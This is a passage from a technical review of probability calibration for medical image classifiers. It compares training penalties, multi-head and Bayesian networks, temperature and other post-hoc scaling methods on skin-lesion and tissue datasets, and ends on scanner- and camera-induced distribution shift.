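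For DenseNet on DermaMNIST, MMCE (0.758, 0.514) and ECE-KDE (0.748, 0.366) both dominate focal loss (0.705, 0.577) and cross-entropy (0.741, 0.573), because their points are further right (more accurate) and lower (better calibrated). ECE-KDE is much better calibrated than MMCE but slightly less accurate, so neither dominates the other. Together they form the Pareto front, which is the set of points that no other point dominates.

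MMCE is more accurate by one percentage point, or about 20 of the 2,005 test images, which could easily be chance. ECE-KDE has a canonical error 0.148 lower. Unless the extra point of accuracy is real and particularly valuable, ECE-KDE looks like the better choice for this network.

The plot for WideResNet on tissue also shows a trade-off. With the ECE-KDE penalty, accuracy falls from 0.933 to 0.921, or about 12 more misclassified tiles per 1,000, while canonical calibration error falls by 0.015, from 0.177 to 0.162. If both changes are real, the improvement in calibration is too small to justify the loss of accuracy, but both are small enough that they may be noise.

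Several additions make the plot more informative:

- Bars in both directions can show the spread over repeated training runs. If the bars of two points overlap heavily, their order may reverse in the next run.
- A line can connect the points for one penalty in order of λ. It shows how much accuracy each further reduction in calibration error costs, and whether the neighbours of the best point are also good.
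- For canonical error, a straight line at twice the error rate shows where an always-certain network would lie. A point well below this line has more than accuracy in its favour.
- The class-frequency model belongs on the plot as a baseline.

On HAM10000, that baseline has an accuracy of 0.669 and a calibration error of zero. Only another perfectly calibrated model could dominate it, so in practice it is always on the Pareto front, even though it is useless. Being on the front is therefore not enough reason to choose a model. To choose among models on the front, a clinic has to decide how much each kind of error matters, for instance by calculating its expected losses at its own biopsy threshold.

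### Does the ECE-KDE penalty win "in all settings"?

Popordanoska and colleagues' penalty Pareto-dominates all three alternatives in six of the eight medical comparisons. The exceptions are the two trade-offs above, WideResNet on tissue and DenseNet on skin. The paper's tables therefore do not support its claim that the penalty Pareto-dominates its competitors "in all settings", for several choices of λ.

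The tables also include CIFAR-10, where the penalty dominates in two of four comparisons, bringing its total to eight of twelve. For the ResNet with stochastic depth, the penalty has the lowest accuracy of the four methods (0.907) and the highest canonical error (0.178), so plain cross-entropy dominates it. For DenseNet, focal loss is slightly better than the penalty on both measures.

The sentence describes a plot with several values of λ for some of the networks, while the tables give one value of λ for every network. Both can be correct if "all settings" means only the plotted ones. The tables are a better guide to how often the penalty will help. The penalty still helped in six of eight comparisons on medical images, which is a good result.

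The mismatch already noted for DenseNet on DermaMNIST, 66% in the text and 0.573 in the table, also appears with the penalty. For λ = 0.2, the value is 45% in the text and 0.366 in the table. The reduction is about 0.21 in both cases. If random variation in training caused the mismatch, the two reductions would probably not be so similar. A different measurement setting, such as the bandwidth, is a more likely explanation. The size of the improvement is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute values in either the text or the table.

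### Choosing λ, and judging a method by its own measure

For both penalties, the tables show only the result with the best-performing weight, λ. This gives the penalties an advantage over cross-entropy, which has no such weight to adjust. If the canonical error varied by chance between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, and a researcher tried five values of λ that had no effect, the best of the five runs would on average have an error 0.035 lower than a typical run. That is more than the improvement for ResNet-110 or WideResNet on tissue, though far less than that for DenseNet.

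The choice of λ can also matter a great deal. For the ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-10, accuracy with the ECE-KDE penalty is 0.907 in the main tables but 0.932 in an appendix on top-label calibration, which uses λ = 0.01. Cross-entropy accuracy is 0.926 in both, so the penalty appears harmful in the main tables and slightly helpful in the appendix. On CIFAR-100, the best λ ranged from 0.001 for one network to 0.5 for another, so a value that works for one architecture may need adjusting for the next.

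When the same estimator serves as both the training penalty and the final score, training may reduce the estimate without reducing the true error. In the earlier example of a kernel so narrow that each image has only one effective neighbour, a perfectly calibrated forecast of 60%, 30% and 10% had an average estimated error of 1.08. If the network instead gives 100% to the most common diagnosis, the true error rises from 0 to 0.8 while the estimate falls to 0.8, so the penalty would favour the worse forecast.

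In a batch of 64 images, few have similar lists of seven or eight predicted probabilities, so this effect plausibly occurs to some extent in practice. But it cannot fully explain the skin-lesion results. If the DenseNet had become certain of every prediction, its canonical error would be about 0.504 at its accuracy of 74.8%, but the measured value was 0.366.

A more independent test is the ordinary binned ECE, which the paper gives only for the CIFAR photographs. On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced it for all four networks:

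| Network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, ECE-KDE penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.128 | 0.090 | −0.4 points |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 0.112 | 0.078 | −0.7 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.073 | 0.037 | +0.8 points |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.092 | 0.080 | None |

This is better evidence because the penalty does not use the bins. Accuracy also fell slightly for two of the networks, although changes of less than one point on 10,000 images are within the paper's margins of error.

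A laboratory can avoid most of these problems by choosing λ on validation images with a rule fixed in advance, such as the lowest log loss. It should give every method the same number of attempts and compare the finished networks on test images, using a measure that none of them was trained to optimize.

### Averaging several heads or several networks

Another way to soften a network's probabilities is to average several forecasts. A deep ensemble does this with networks trained separately from different random starting points. If two networks give the true diagnosis probabilities of 90% and 30%, their average is 60%. The log loss of that average is 0.51, while the average of their individual losses is 0.65. The log loss of an averaged forecast can never exceed the average loss of its members, because the logarithm curves downwards. Calibration has no such guarantee, and averaging underconfident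 forecasts can make them more underconfident.

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computing as one network, in training and in use. In *Multi-Head Multi-Loss Model Calibration*, Galdran, Verjans and colleagues (2023) propose a substitute that takes less computing. They replace the last layer of a single network with several parallel layers, called heads, and average the heads' probabilities. For ResNet-50 and four diagnoses, each extra head adds only about 8,200 weights to a network of about 23 million.

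Heads that train on the same loss may all learn the same thing, so each has its own class weights. With M heads, the loss is

Loss = −log p̄_y − Σ_m ω_{m,y} × log p_{m,y}

where y is the true diagnosis, p̄_y is its average probability over the heads, p_{m,y} is its probability from head m, and ω_{m,y} is the weight that head m gives to that diagnosis. With four diagnoses and two heads, the first head might have weights of 2, ½, 2 and ½, and the second the reverse.

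These weights deliberately distort each head. Suppose that 80% of a group of tiles belong to class A and 20% to class B, and that the first head has weights of 2 for A and ½ for B. If each head minimised only its own term, the first would give A a probability of 94% and the second, with the weights reversed, would give it 50%, for an average of 72%. So the method may reduce overconfidence partly by building in some underconfidence, much as label smoothing does. The first term of the loss, which has no class weights, pulls the average back towards 80%.

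Galdran and colleagues tested the method on Chaoyang, a collection of 6,160 colon tissue images in four classes with many ambiguous labels. These are their results for ResNet-50, averaged over five training runs except for the ensemble:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head, cross-entropy | 80.7% | 0.058 | 0.535 |
| Label smoothing | 74.8% | 0.026 | 0.643 |
| Mixup | 76.0% | 0.037 | 0.627 |
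| Liang and colleagues' penalty | 76.2% | 0.058 | 0.621 |
| Two heads, same loss | 81.0% | 0.044 | 0.514 |
| Two heads, different weights | 80.3% | 0.045 | 0.519 |
| Four heads, different weights | 81.1% | 0.031 | 0.494 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.2% | 0.024 | 0.466 |

Label smoothing shows the trade-off most clearly, since it more than halved the ECE but lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. Log loss, which reflects both calibration and accuracy, got worse. The ECE also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Liang and colleagues' penalty lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and left the ECE almost unchanged. It is odd that all these methods reduced accuracy so much, since they work in quite different ways. Their shared training settings may have suited them poorly.

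The deep ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than every other method in the table, so a laboratory with enough computing power can improve calibration without losing accuracy. The four-head network also improved on the single head in both accuracy and calibration. For ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN, the four-head network had a much lower ECE than the ensemble (0.018 against 0.052) but slightly lower accuracy (82.2% against 83.0%).

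It is less clear that the different class weights are responsible. With two heads, the weights barely changed ResNet-50's ECE (0.044 without them, 0.045 with them) but reduced a Swin transformer's from 0.082 to 0.050. Galdran and colleagues did not test four heads that all used the same loss on these images, so the further gain from two heads to four may come simply from averaging more predictions.

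Softening the training targets can make calibration worse. On Kvasir, an endoscopy dataset with 23 very imbalanced classes, label smoothing raised ResNet-50's ECE from 0.063 to 0.146 and lowered its accuracy from 89.9% to 88.1%. Galdran and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes and their imbalance. Skin-lesion datasets have fewer classes but a similar imbalance, which is a reason to check label smoothing before using it there.

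### A Bayesian ResNet-50 for skin lesions

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. To classify an image, the computer draws random weights from these distributions, runs the network, and repeats this many times. It averages the results to get a prediction, so the method resembles an ensemble whose members all come from one training run.

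Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, trained a Bayesian version of ResNet-50 on the seven diagnoses in HAM10000 and averaged 80 sampled predictions for each image. They kept only one image of each lesion so that the same lesion could not appear in both the training and test sets. This left 754 images for testing.

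They added a penalty that treats right and wrong answers differently. It raises the confidence of correct answers below 90% and lowers that of wrong answers above 90%. It also acts on the entropy, which measures how widely a forecast spreads its probability. For correct answers above 90%, the penalty pushes the entropy down, and for wrong answers below 90%, it pushes the entropy up. If δ_i is the distance of image i from its goal, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the loss is

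Loss = cross-entropy + KL term + β × Σ_i −log(1 − δ_i)

The KL term keeps the weight distributions close to a simple starting distribution. For the skin lesions, β was zero for the first 30 passes through the data and 0.6 afterwards.

With the penalty, accuracy rose from 81% to 85% and balanced accuracy from 64% to 66%, although these are single runs and moles alone make up 72% of the images. The evidence on calibration is much weaker. Xu and colleagues compare the two versions by the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or incorrect and uncertain, which rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Neither version did better on this measure than it would have if every prediction were labelled certain, which would give a score equal to its accuracy (0.81 without the penalty and 0.85 with it).

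The top-label ECE with the penalty was 0.0925, which is high even for a small test set. Xu and colleagues give no ECE for the version without the penalty, and they did not train an ordinary ResNet-50 on these images, so it is unknown whether the penalty or the Bayesian approach improved calibration.

The class weighting in the cross-entropy loss is one likely source of the error. To help the network learn rare diagnoses, Xu and colleagues weighted each class in inverse proportion to its frequency, so a melanoma counts 8.8 times as much as a mole. For a lesion that is either a mole or a melanoma, a true melanoma risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The weighted loss is lowest when the network predicts odds of 8.8 to 19, or a risk of 32%. Weighting may help a network recognise melanomas, but it also makes the raw scores overstate the probability of melanoma.

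The entropy goal could cause the opposite error. If the network calls a melanoma a mole with 80% confidence, entropy is highest when the other 20% is divided equally among the six remaining diagnoses. Melanoma then gets 3.3%, below the 4.8% biopsy threshold. But the cross-entropy term pushes melanoma's probability up, so the final value depends on the balance between the two terms. A clinic would need the class-wise error for melanoma to know which effect is larger.

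## Correcting the probabilities after training

A laboratory can also use post-hoc calibration, which corrects a trained network's output probabilities without changing its weights. This requires labelled images that the network has not trained on, but very little computing, and it works even on a commercial product whose inner workings the hospital cannot see. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, the temperature T. It often makes the probability of the top class much better calibrated, but it is less reliable for the probabilities of the other classes, which often determine whether a patient has a biopsy.

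### Fitting a temperature

The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside labelled images from patients who appear in neither the training nor the test images. Run the network on them once and store the logits.
2. Choose a trial value of T, divide all the stored logits by it, apply softmax, and calculate the average log loss.
3. Try other values and keep the T with the lowest loss.
4. Divide the logits of every later image by that T.
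5. Measure accuracy and calibration on the test images, with and without the correction.

In symbols, T is the positive number that minimises

−Σ_i log [exp(z_{i,y} / T) / Σ_k exp(z_{i,k} / T)]

where z_{i,k} is the logit of diagnosis k for held-out image i, and y is that image's true diagnosis. A T above 1 lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. For the earlier photograph with logits of 3, 1 and 0.5, a T of 2 changes the probabilities from 82%, 11% and 7% to 60%, 22% and 17%.

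The top-ranked diagnosis stays the same because the ratio of any two probabilities after scaling is

p_a / p_b = exp((z_a − z_b) / T)

If z_a is larger than z_b, this ratio is above 1 for every positive T. The whole ranking of diagnoses for an image therefore stays the same, and so does the accuracy.

A hospital that has only the model's probabilities can use their logarithms as logits. Each logarithm equals the original logit minus a constant that is the same for every diagnosis, which softmax cancels.

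Software can fail to find the best T, although the search should be easy because the loss has a single lowest point as 1/T varies. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) compared implementations in 1,365 experiments on tabular data. The original code by Guo and colleagues often failed to converge and raised the average log loss by 0.028, while a sound implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the fault.

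A poor fit may also explain an odd result in Mozafari, Gomes and colleagues (2019), *Unsupervised Temperature Scaling*. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, ordinary temperature scaling gave a T of 2.96 and left the ECE unchanged at 0.043. The paper's variant, which needs no labels, gave a T of 2.01, with a lower log loss and an ECE of 0.015 on the same test images, so a single temperature could have corrected this network well.

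### The biopsy example after scaling

In the earlier example, a network gave 1,000 lesions a 3% probability of melanoma when the true risk was 8%. With only two possible diagnoses, temperature scaling divides the log odds by the temperature T. The log odds are −3.476 at 3% and −2.442 at 8%, so the right temperature is 3.476 / 2.442, or about 1.42. The corrected probability of 8% exceeds the 4.8% biopsy threshold, so the clinic avoids the 680 units of loss that the miscalibration caused.

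The same T applies to every other lesion, whether or not its score needed correcting. A score of 1.5% becomes 5.0%, which also crosses the threshold. If another 1,000 lesions had a score of 1.5% and that was their true risk, sending them home would miss 15 melanomas, a loss of 300 units. Taking biopsies from all of them would give a loss of 985 units. The correction would increase the loss on this group by 685 units, slightly more than it reduced the loss on the other group.

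With more than two diagnoses, the effect of T on the melanoma probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. At the same T of 1.42, a 3% melanoma probability rises to 8.0% if the other 97% belongs to one diagnosis, but only to 6.6% if it is split 50% and 47% between two.

For the same reason, scaling can change which images have the least confident predictions. Suppose a network gives one image a confidence of 55% and divides the remainder equally among six other diagnoses. It gives a second image 53% and assigns the remaining 47% to a single alternative. A T of 1.42 lowers the first confidence to 40% but the second only to 52%. Frenkel and Goldberger, in *Calibration of Medical Imaging Classification Systems with Weight Scaling*, found that temperature scaling reversed the confidence order of 3% of image pairs in their HAM10000 test set. Such reversals can change which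 cases a hospital refers to a specialist, although the predicted diagnoses stay the same.

Fitting even one parameter takes a reasonable number of held-out images. Suppose a two-class network has the same confidence on every image. The log loss is then lowest when the scaled confidence equals the accuracy on the held-out images. If the true accuracy is 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points with 140 images and 0.9 points with 1,000.

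### Canonical error rose for most of the four networks

Popordanoska and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to their four networks. These are the canonical errors for the versions trained with plain cross-entropy:

| Images | Network | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kather 2016 | ResNet-110 | 0.335 | 0.304 |
| Kather 2016 | ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 0.329 | 0.334 |
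| Kather 2016 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.177 | 0.259 |
| Kather 2016 | DenseNet-40 | 0.244 | 0.251 |
| DermaMNIST | ResNet-110 | 0.579 | 0.602 |
| DermaMNIST | ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 0.534 | 0.571 |
| DermaMNIST | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.546 | 0.599 |
| DermaMNIST | DenseNet-40 | 0.573 | 0.578 |

The error rose in seven of the eight cases and fell only for the plain ResNet on tissue. WideResNet on tissue had the largest increase, 0.082, and lost its lead to DenseNet.

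Scaling also raised the error for networks trained with the ECE-KDE penalty and for those trained with MMCE, in six of eight medical cases each. For WideResNet on skin lesions, it removed the benefit of the ECE-KDE penalty. The error was 0.455 with the penalty and 0.546 without it before scaling, and 0.599 for both afterwards.

Popordanoska and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is less effective for stricter forms of calibration. They cite an earlier finding by Kull and colleagues that a scaled network can have well-calibrated confidence but a much larger class-wise error.

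### How a correct confidence can hide worse forecasts

Suppose a network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless lesions classifies 1,000 lesions, each with 90% confidence. It calls 800 of them harmless, and 90% of those classifications are correct. It calls the other 200 melanomas, and only 40% of those are correct. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the log loss is lowest at a T of about 1.58, which lowers every confidence to 80%.

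| Network's first choice | Lesions | Melanoma probability before | Melanoma probability after | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 800 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Melanoma | 200 | 90% | 80% | 40% |

Scaling reduces the top-label error from 0.10 to zero, but it also doubles the melanoma probability for the 800 predictions of "harmless", whose scores were already correct. The L1 canonical error rises from 0.20 to 0.32.

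Before the correction, a clinic with a 17% biopsy threshold would have sent those 800 patients home and missed 80 melanomas, for a loss of 400 units. After the correction, it would biopsy all 800, 720 of them unnecessarily, for a loss of 720 units. Although the correction made the confidence perfect on average, it increased the clinic's loss by 320 units.

In skin-lesion collections, this could happen if a network is well calibrated when it predicts "mole" and overconfident when it predicts a rarer diagnosis. With more diagnoses, a high T also raises the probability of those that the network had rightly almost ruled out. For example, a T of 1.42 turns a forecast of 90%, 9% and 1% into 81%, 16% and 3%. If the 1% was correct, the new probability is more than three times too high.

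Scaling worsens some measures in the example with 1,000 lesions, but it lowers the squared canonical error from 0.10 to 0.08 and the log loss from 0.545 to 0.500. Both fall because they penalise large errors heavily and scaling reduces the largest one. Scaling would not affect decisions at a clinic with a 4.8% threshold, which would biopsy every lesion either way.

The ECE-KDE estimator itself may account for part of the increase in the four-network results. When its bandwidth is too narrow, the estimate is close to 2 × (1 − the average probability of the true diagnosis). For example, a two-class network that always has a confidence of 99% and is right 80% of the time has a true canonical error of 0.38 and an estimate of 0.41. If scaling lowers its confidence to 80% and leaves it perfectly calibrated, the true error drops to zero but the estimate rises to 0.64.

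Log loss would help separate a real increase from this artefact. Multiplying the logits by T reverses temperature scaling, so scaling leaves the refinement unchanged, and any change in log loss on a large test set reflects a change in calibration. The table of results gives only the canonical error, so it is weak evidence that scaling harmed these networks. It does show that calibrated confidence is not enough to assume the full forecast is calibrated.

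### Corrections with more numbers to fit

Other methods can correct each diagnosis differently. Vector scaling multiplies each diagnosis's logit by its own factor and adds its own constant, called an offset. Matrix scaling makes each corrected logit a weighted sum of all the original logits, plus an offset. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that this is the same as training a logistic regression on the network's logits. Dirichlet calibration has the same form as matrix scaling but works on the logarithms of the probabilities, and it penalizes large offsets and large effects of one diagnosis on another.

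| Method | Numbers to fit, 7 diagnoses | Numbers to fit, 8 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 14 | 16 |
| Matrix scaling or Dirichlet calibration | 56 | 72 |

Adding an offset to a class's logit can correct errors that temperature scaling cannot. In the Bayesian ResNet-50 described earlier, the training loss weighted each melanoma 8.8 times as heavily as a mole, which turns a true melanoma risk of 5% into a predicted 32%. Subtracting log 8.8, or about 2.2, from the melanoma logit reverses this for every lesion that is either a melanoma or a mole. A temperature of 0.26 would also bring the 32% down to 5%, but where the true risk is 20%, it would raise the prediction from 69% to 95%.

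Another approach, called one-versus-rest, corrects one diagnosis at a time. It fits one curve for melanoma against everything else, another for moles against everything else, and so on, then rescales the corrected probabilities so that they add up to one. The rescaling can disturb the calibration of each class. If the curves are fitted with isotonic regression, they can also assign a diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, which gives an infinite log loss if that diagnosis turns out to be correct.

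These methods can all change the first-ranked diagnosis, so a laboratory has to measure accuracy again. They also need more data, especially for rare diagnoses. A tenth of HAM10000 contains about 1,000 images but only 11 or 12 dermatofibromas, so vector scaling estimates that class's multiplier and offset from very little evidence.

In the tabular experiments of Berta and colleagues, ordinary matrix scaling worsened log loss on almost half the datasets. Their structured version of matrix scaling fits a temperature first and then penalises any further adjustment, with a weaker penalty when there are more calibration samples. It improved log loss the most on average, by 0.021, compared with 0.015 for temperature scaling and 0.009 for Dirichlet calibration with a fixed penalty.

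The structured method improved only slightly on temperature scaling for CNNs on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.128 to 0.206 for DenseNet-40, the two versions of ResNet-110 and a 32-layer Wide ResNet, and the structured method lowered it by at most a further 0.010. On CIFAR-100, ordinary matrix scaling must fit 10,100 parameters, and it raised the log loss of the same four networks by 25 to 38, which makes the forecasts useless.

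*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) later compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, including some on skin lesions. Smooth corrections generally did better than those based on bins. The researchers ranked methods by how much they improved the Brier score and log loss on test data. Unlike ECE, these scores also penalise a correction that loses information about the patients by merging different forecasts.

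### Weight scaling on HAM10000

Frenkel and Goldberger's alternative, weight scaling, mixes the network's forecast with equal probabilities for all K diagnoses:

new p_k = α × p_k + (1 − α) / K

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. In the version that did best, the researchers sort the held-out images into bins by confidence and choose a separate α for each bin. If a bin has an average confidence C and an accuracy A, the weight that makes them match is

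α = (A − 1/K) / (C − 1/K)

With seven diagnoses, a confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, α is 0.876. The diagnoses within each image keep the same ranking. Images in the same bin also keep their order of confidence, though images in different bins may not.

Frenkel and Goldberger fine-tuned three pretrained networks on HAM10000, with 1,001 images for calibration and 1,001 for testing. These are the top-label ECEs:

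| Correction | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.077 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Vector scaling | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.036 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Weight scaling, one α | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| Weight scaling, one α per bin | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

Weight scaling by bin had the lowest ECE for all three networks. On a test set of this size, a perfectly calibrated network could easily have an ECE of 0.01 to 0.02 by chance, so the method's advantage over temperature scaling is uncertain for ResNet-50 and clearer for VGG-16. The comparison also favors weight scaling by bin because the method adjusts confidence to match accuracy within bins, and ECE measures how closely the two match within bins.

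Weight scaling raises small probabilities, which is a serious drawback for a skin clinic. With an α of 0.876, every diagnosis receives at least (1 − 0.876) / 7, or 1.8%. A dermatofibroma that the network had ruled out would then receive a higher probability than its 1.1% share of the collection. If a clinic's biopsy threshold is 1%, every patient in that bin would have a biopsy because of the melanoma probability alone. Weight scaling also cannot raise confidence, so it cannot correct underconfident networks.

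On a three-class set of chest X-rays with only 112 calibration images, vector scaling raised DenseNet-121's ECE from 0.063 to 0.297, and matrix scaling raised it to 0.208. Frenkel and Goldberger attribute these failures to the small number of classes. The small calibration set seems a more likely cause, but vector scaling fits only six parameters here, so the fitting may also have been faulty.

### Fitting the temperature near the biopsy threshold

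If a clinic's threshold is certain to be below 50%, it can fit the temperature T only to the relevant images, those with a predicted malignancy probability below 50%. McKenna and Carse tried this on ISIC 2019, fitting one temperature to all the validation images and another only to those below 50%. Dividing a logit by a positive number never moves a probability across 50%, so the second group contains the same images whatever the value of T.

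| Network | Correction | ECE below 50% | ECE above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | None | 0.026 | 0.053 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Ordinary scaling | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Threshold-focused scaling | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-101 | None | 0.030 | 0.038 |
| ResNet-101 | Ordinary scaling | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| ResNet-101 | Threshold-focused scaling | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Ordinary scaling achieved most of the improvement for both networks. For EfficientNet-B7, the focused version lowered the calibration error for predicted probabilities below 50% by another 0.002 but doubled it for those above 50%. That tradeoff is reasonable if the score is used only to decide on a biopsy, but not if the doctor also tells patients their risk. McKenna and Carse suggest that a system could report exact probabilities in the well-calibrated range and show only "malignant is more probable than benign"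 above it.

They also trained both networks to choose among seven diagnoses, three benign and four malignant, and measured class-wise error. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced this error for both networks, whether the first-ranked diagnosis was benign or malignant. For EfficientNet-B7, it fell from 0.016 to 0.010 when that diagnosis was benign and from 0.026 to 0.012 when it was malignant. A single temperature can therefore improve the probabilities of lower-ranked classes as well as the confidence, at least on average, even though the canonical errors of the 2022 networks rose.

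### When the network starts out underconfident

A fitted T below 1 means that the network was underconfident on the held-out images. Scaling then raises its confidence, which is risky if those images were easier to classify than the ones it will classify later.

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* (Güneş, 2026) applies temperature scaling to two CNNs on a balanced subset of HAM10000, with 1,000 images each of moles, melanomas and benign keratoses. A temperature (T) of 1.37 lowered ResNet-18's ECE from 0.119 to 0.059, but the fitted T of 0.84 raised EfficientNet-B0's ECE from 0.043 to 0.064. Güneş explains that EfficientNet-B0 was already well calibrated and slightly underconfident.

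That does not explain why raising its confidence made its calibration worse. A third network in the study, a newer design called Mamba that processes the image as a sequence of patches, classified 75% of the validation images correctly but only 69% of the test images. If EfficientNet-B0 was also more accurate on the validation images, it could be underconfident on them but not on the test images, and a T of 0.84 would then make it overconfident on the test images.

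The increase might also be due to chance. Güneş trained each network once, and with a test set of roughly 600 images and 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of around 0.04. The improvement for ResNet-18 is too large to attribute to chance.

Temperature scaling helped the Mamba network little on PathMNIST, where a T of 1.14 lowered its ECE only from 0.132 to 0.119. Güneş attributes the remaining error to tissue types that look alike, but scaling could still have lowered the network's confidence to match its lower accuracy on similar tissues. Overlap between PathMNIST's training and validation slides is a more likely cause, because it would make the fitted temperature too low for the test images.

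*AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models* (Aboshosha, Ul Rehman and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on distinguishing mpox, a viral disease that causes skin lesions, from other rashes and healthy skin. The researchers divided 876 photographs into five parts and tested on each part in turn, fitting a new temperature each time. Averaged over the five tests, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a vision transformer from 0.094 to 0.081 and that of an ensemble of seven networks from 0.114 to 0.104. It raised the ECE of two CNNs, ConvNeXt-Tiny (from 0.077 to 0.085) and MobileNetV3 (from 0.103 to 0.107).

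Both CNNs had fitted temperatures of about 0.5 to 0.8 in several tests. Aboshosha and colleagues write that scaling slightly amplified the networks' underconfidence, but a temperature below 1 raises confidence, so scaling more likely raised their confidence too far. Each temperature was fitted on only about 140 images, and each test used about 175. With so few images, the changes in ECE are too small to mean much.

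The training method probably caused the initial underconfidence. Both CNNs were trained with focal loss and label smoothing, which lower confidence. The researchers also averaged each prediction over 16 altered copies of the photograph, which tends to lower confidence further.

### Focal loss followed by scaling

Focal loss makes predicted probabilities less extreme, which can offset the overconfidence of an overfitted network. Komisarenko and Kull relate this effect to temperature scaling in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*.

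A temperature can undo most of that pull. In the earlier two-class example, focal loss turned true frequencies of 80% and 99% into forecasts of 59% and 78%. Dividing the log odds by a temperature T of 0.28 brings both forecasts back to within about a percentage point of the true frequency. In a real network, overfitting also raises the confidence, so the best T is usually higher than 0.28 and may be above 1. A single temperature can still correct for both effects if they mainly stretch or shrink the logits.

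In experiments on a dermatology collection with several diagnoses and a two-class histopathology collection, focal loss followed by temperature scaling gave strong calibration and accuracy, provided that the focal loss had suitable settings. In the same experiments, fitting the temperature T with various measures of calibration instead of log loss brought little or no advantage. Log loss is therefore a sensible default, and it does not require choosing bins.

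In the four-network comparison, temperature scaling reduced the canonical calibration error in five of eight medical cases for networks trained with focal loss, but in only one of eight for those trained with plain cross-entropy. On the tissue data, it lowered the error of the focal-loss ResNet with stochastic depth from 0.209 to 0.122. On the skin lesion data, focal loss had lowered every network's accuracy by at least two percentage points, and temperature scaling cannot reverse that drop.

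### Comparing architectures before and after correction

An uncorrected calibration error combines two kinds of fault. The logits may be too large or too small overall, which one number can fix, or the network may be overconfident about some kinds of image and not others. A network with a large fault of the first kind can look much worse than its rivals and then overtake them once a laboratory has fitted a temperature. The best-calibrated network changed in each of these comparisons:

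| Images and measure | Best before scaling | Best after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Kather 2016, canonical error | WideResNet-28-10 (0.177) | DenseNet-40 (0.251) |
| HAM10000, seven diagnoses, ECE | DenseNet-121 (0.049) | ResNet-50 (0.018) |
| HAM10000, three diagnoses, ECE | EfficientNet-B0 (0.043) | ResNet-18 (0.059) |
| ISIC 2019, ECE above 50% | ResNet-101 (0.038) | EfficientNet-B7 (0.014) |

Scaling does not always change the order of the networks. On DermaMNIST, the ResNet with stochastic depth had the lowest canonical error with and without scaling, and EfficientNet-B7 was better than ResNet-101 below 50% in both cases. Some of the reversals in the table could also be due to chance, particularly the one between EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-18.

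The corrected figures are the better guide for a laboratory that can fit a temperature, but the uncorrected figures still matter to a hospital that has no labelled images of its own or buys a system whose maker does not correct the output. A fair comparison uses the same calibration images and correction method for every network, and refits the correction after each training run. The fitted temperatures are also worth reporting because they show whether each network was overconfident or underconfident before correction.

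Not correcting the probabilities should be one of the options. Across all architectures and training losses that Popordanoska and colleagues tested on tissue images, the lowest canonical calibration error after scaling was 0.122, for the ResNet with stochastic depth and focal loss. DenseNet with the ECE-KDE penalty had a lower error before scaling, 0.114, and scaling raised it to 0.154.

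## Testing calibration on other hospitals, cameras and patients

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers took their training, calibration and test images from the same collection. A hospital that installs the network will use it on its own patients, with its own equipment. Any difference between the training images and the images in use is called a distribution shift. It can make well-calibrated probabilities wrong, and a correction fitted beforehand may not fix them.

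### Stains, cameras and disease frequency

Tissue slides look different between hospitals because laboratories follow different protocols, prepare tissue differently and use different scanners, as *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* explains. Changing the scanner alone can greatly affect performance. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested networks that find dividing cells in breast cancer, using 200 tumours and four scanners. It scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with sensitivity (the share of true cases found). Networks trained on images from a single scanner averaged 0.683 on images from that scanner and 0.325 on images from a different one.

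Calibration can worsen even when a model separates the classes well. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides scanned on different devices. The AUROC stayed largely stable, but calibration changed with the scanner, and neither a model's size nor the scale of its pretraining reliably predicted how robust it was. Suppose, for example, that a new scanner adds 1 to the tumour logit of every tile in a two-class task. The tiles keep the same ranking, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a tumour probability of 20% becomes about 40%.

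Skin photographs change with the camera. Phone photographs vary much more in distance and lighting than dermoscopic ones.

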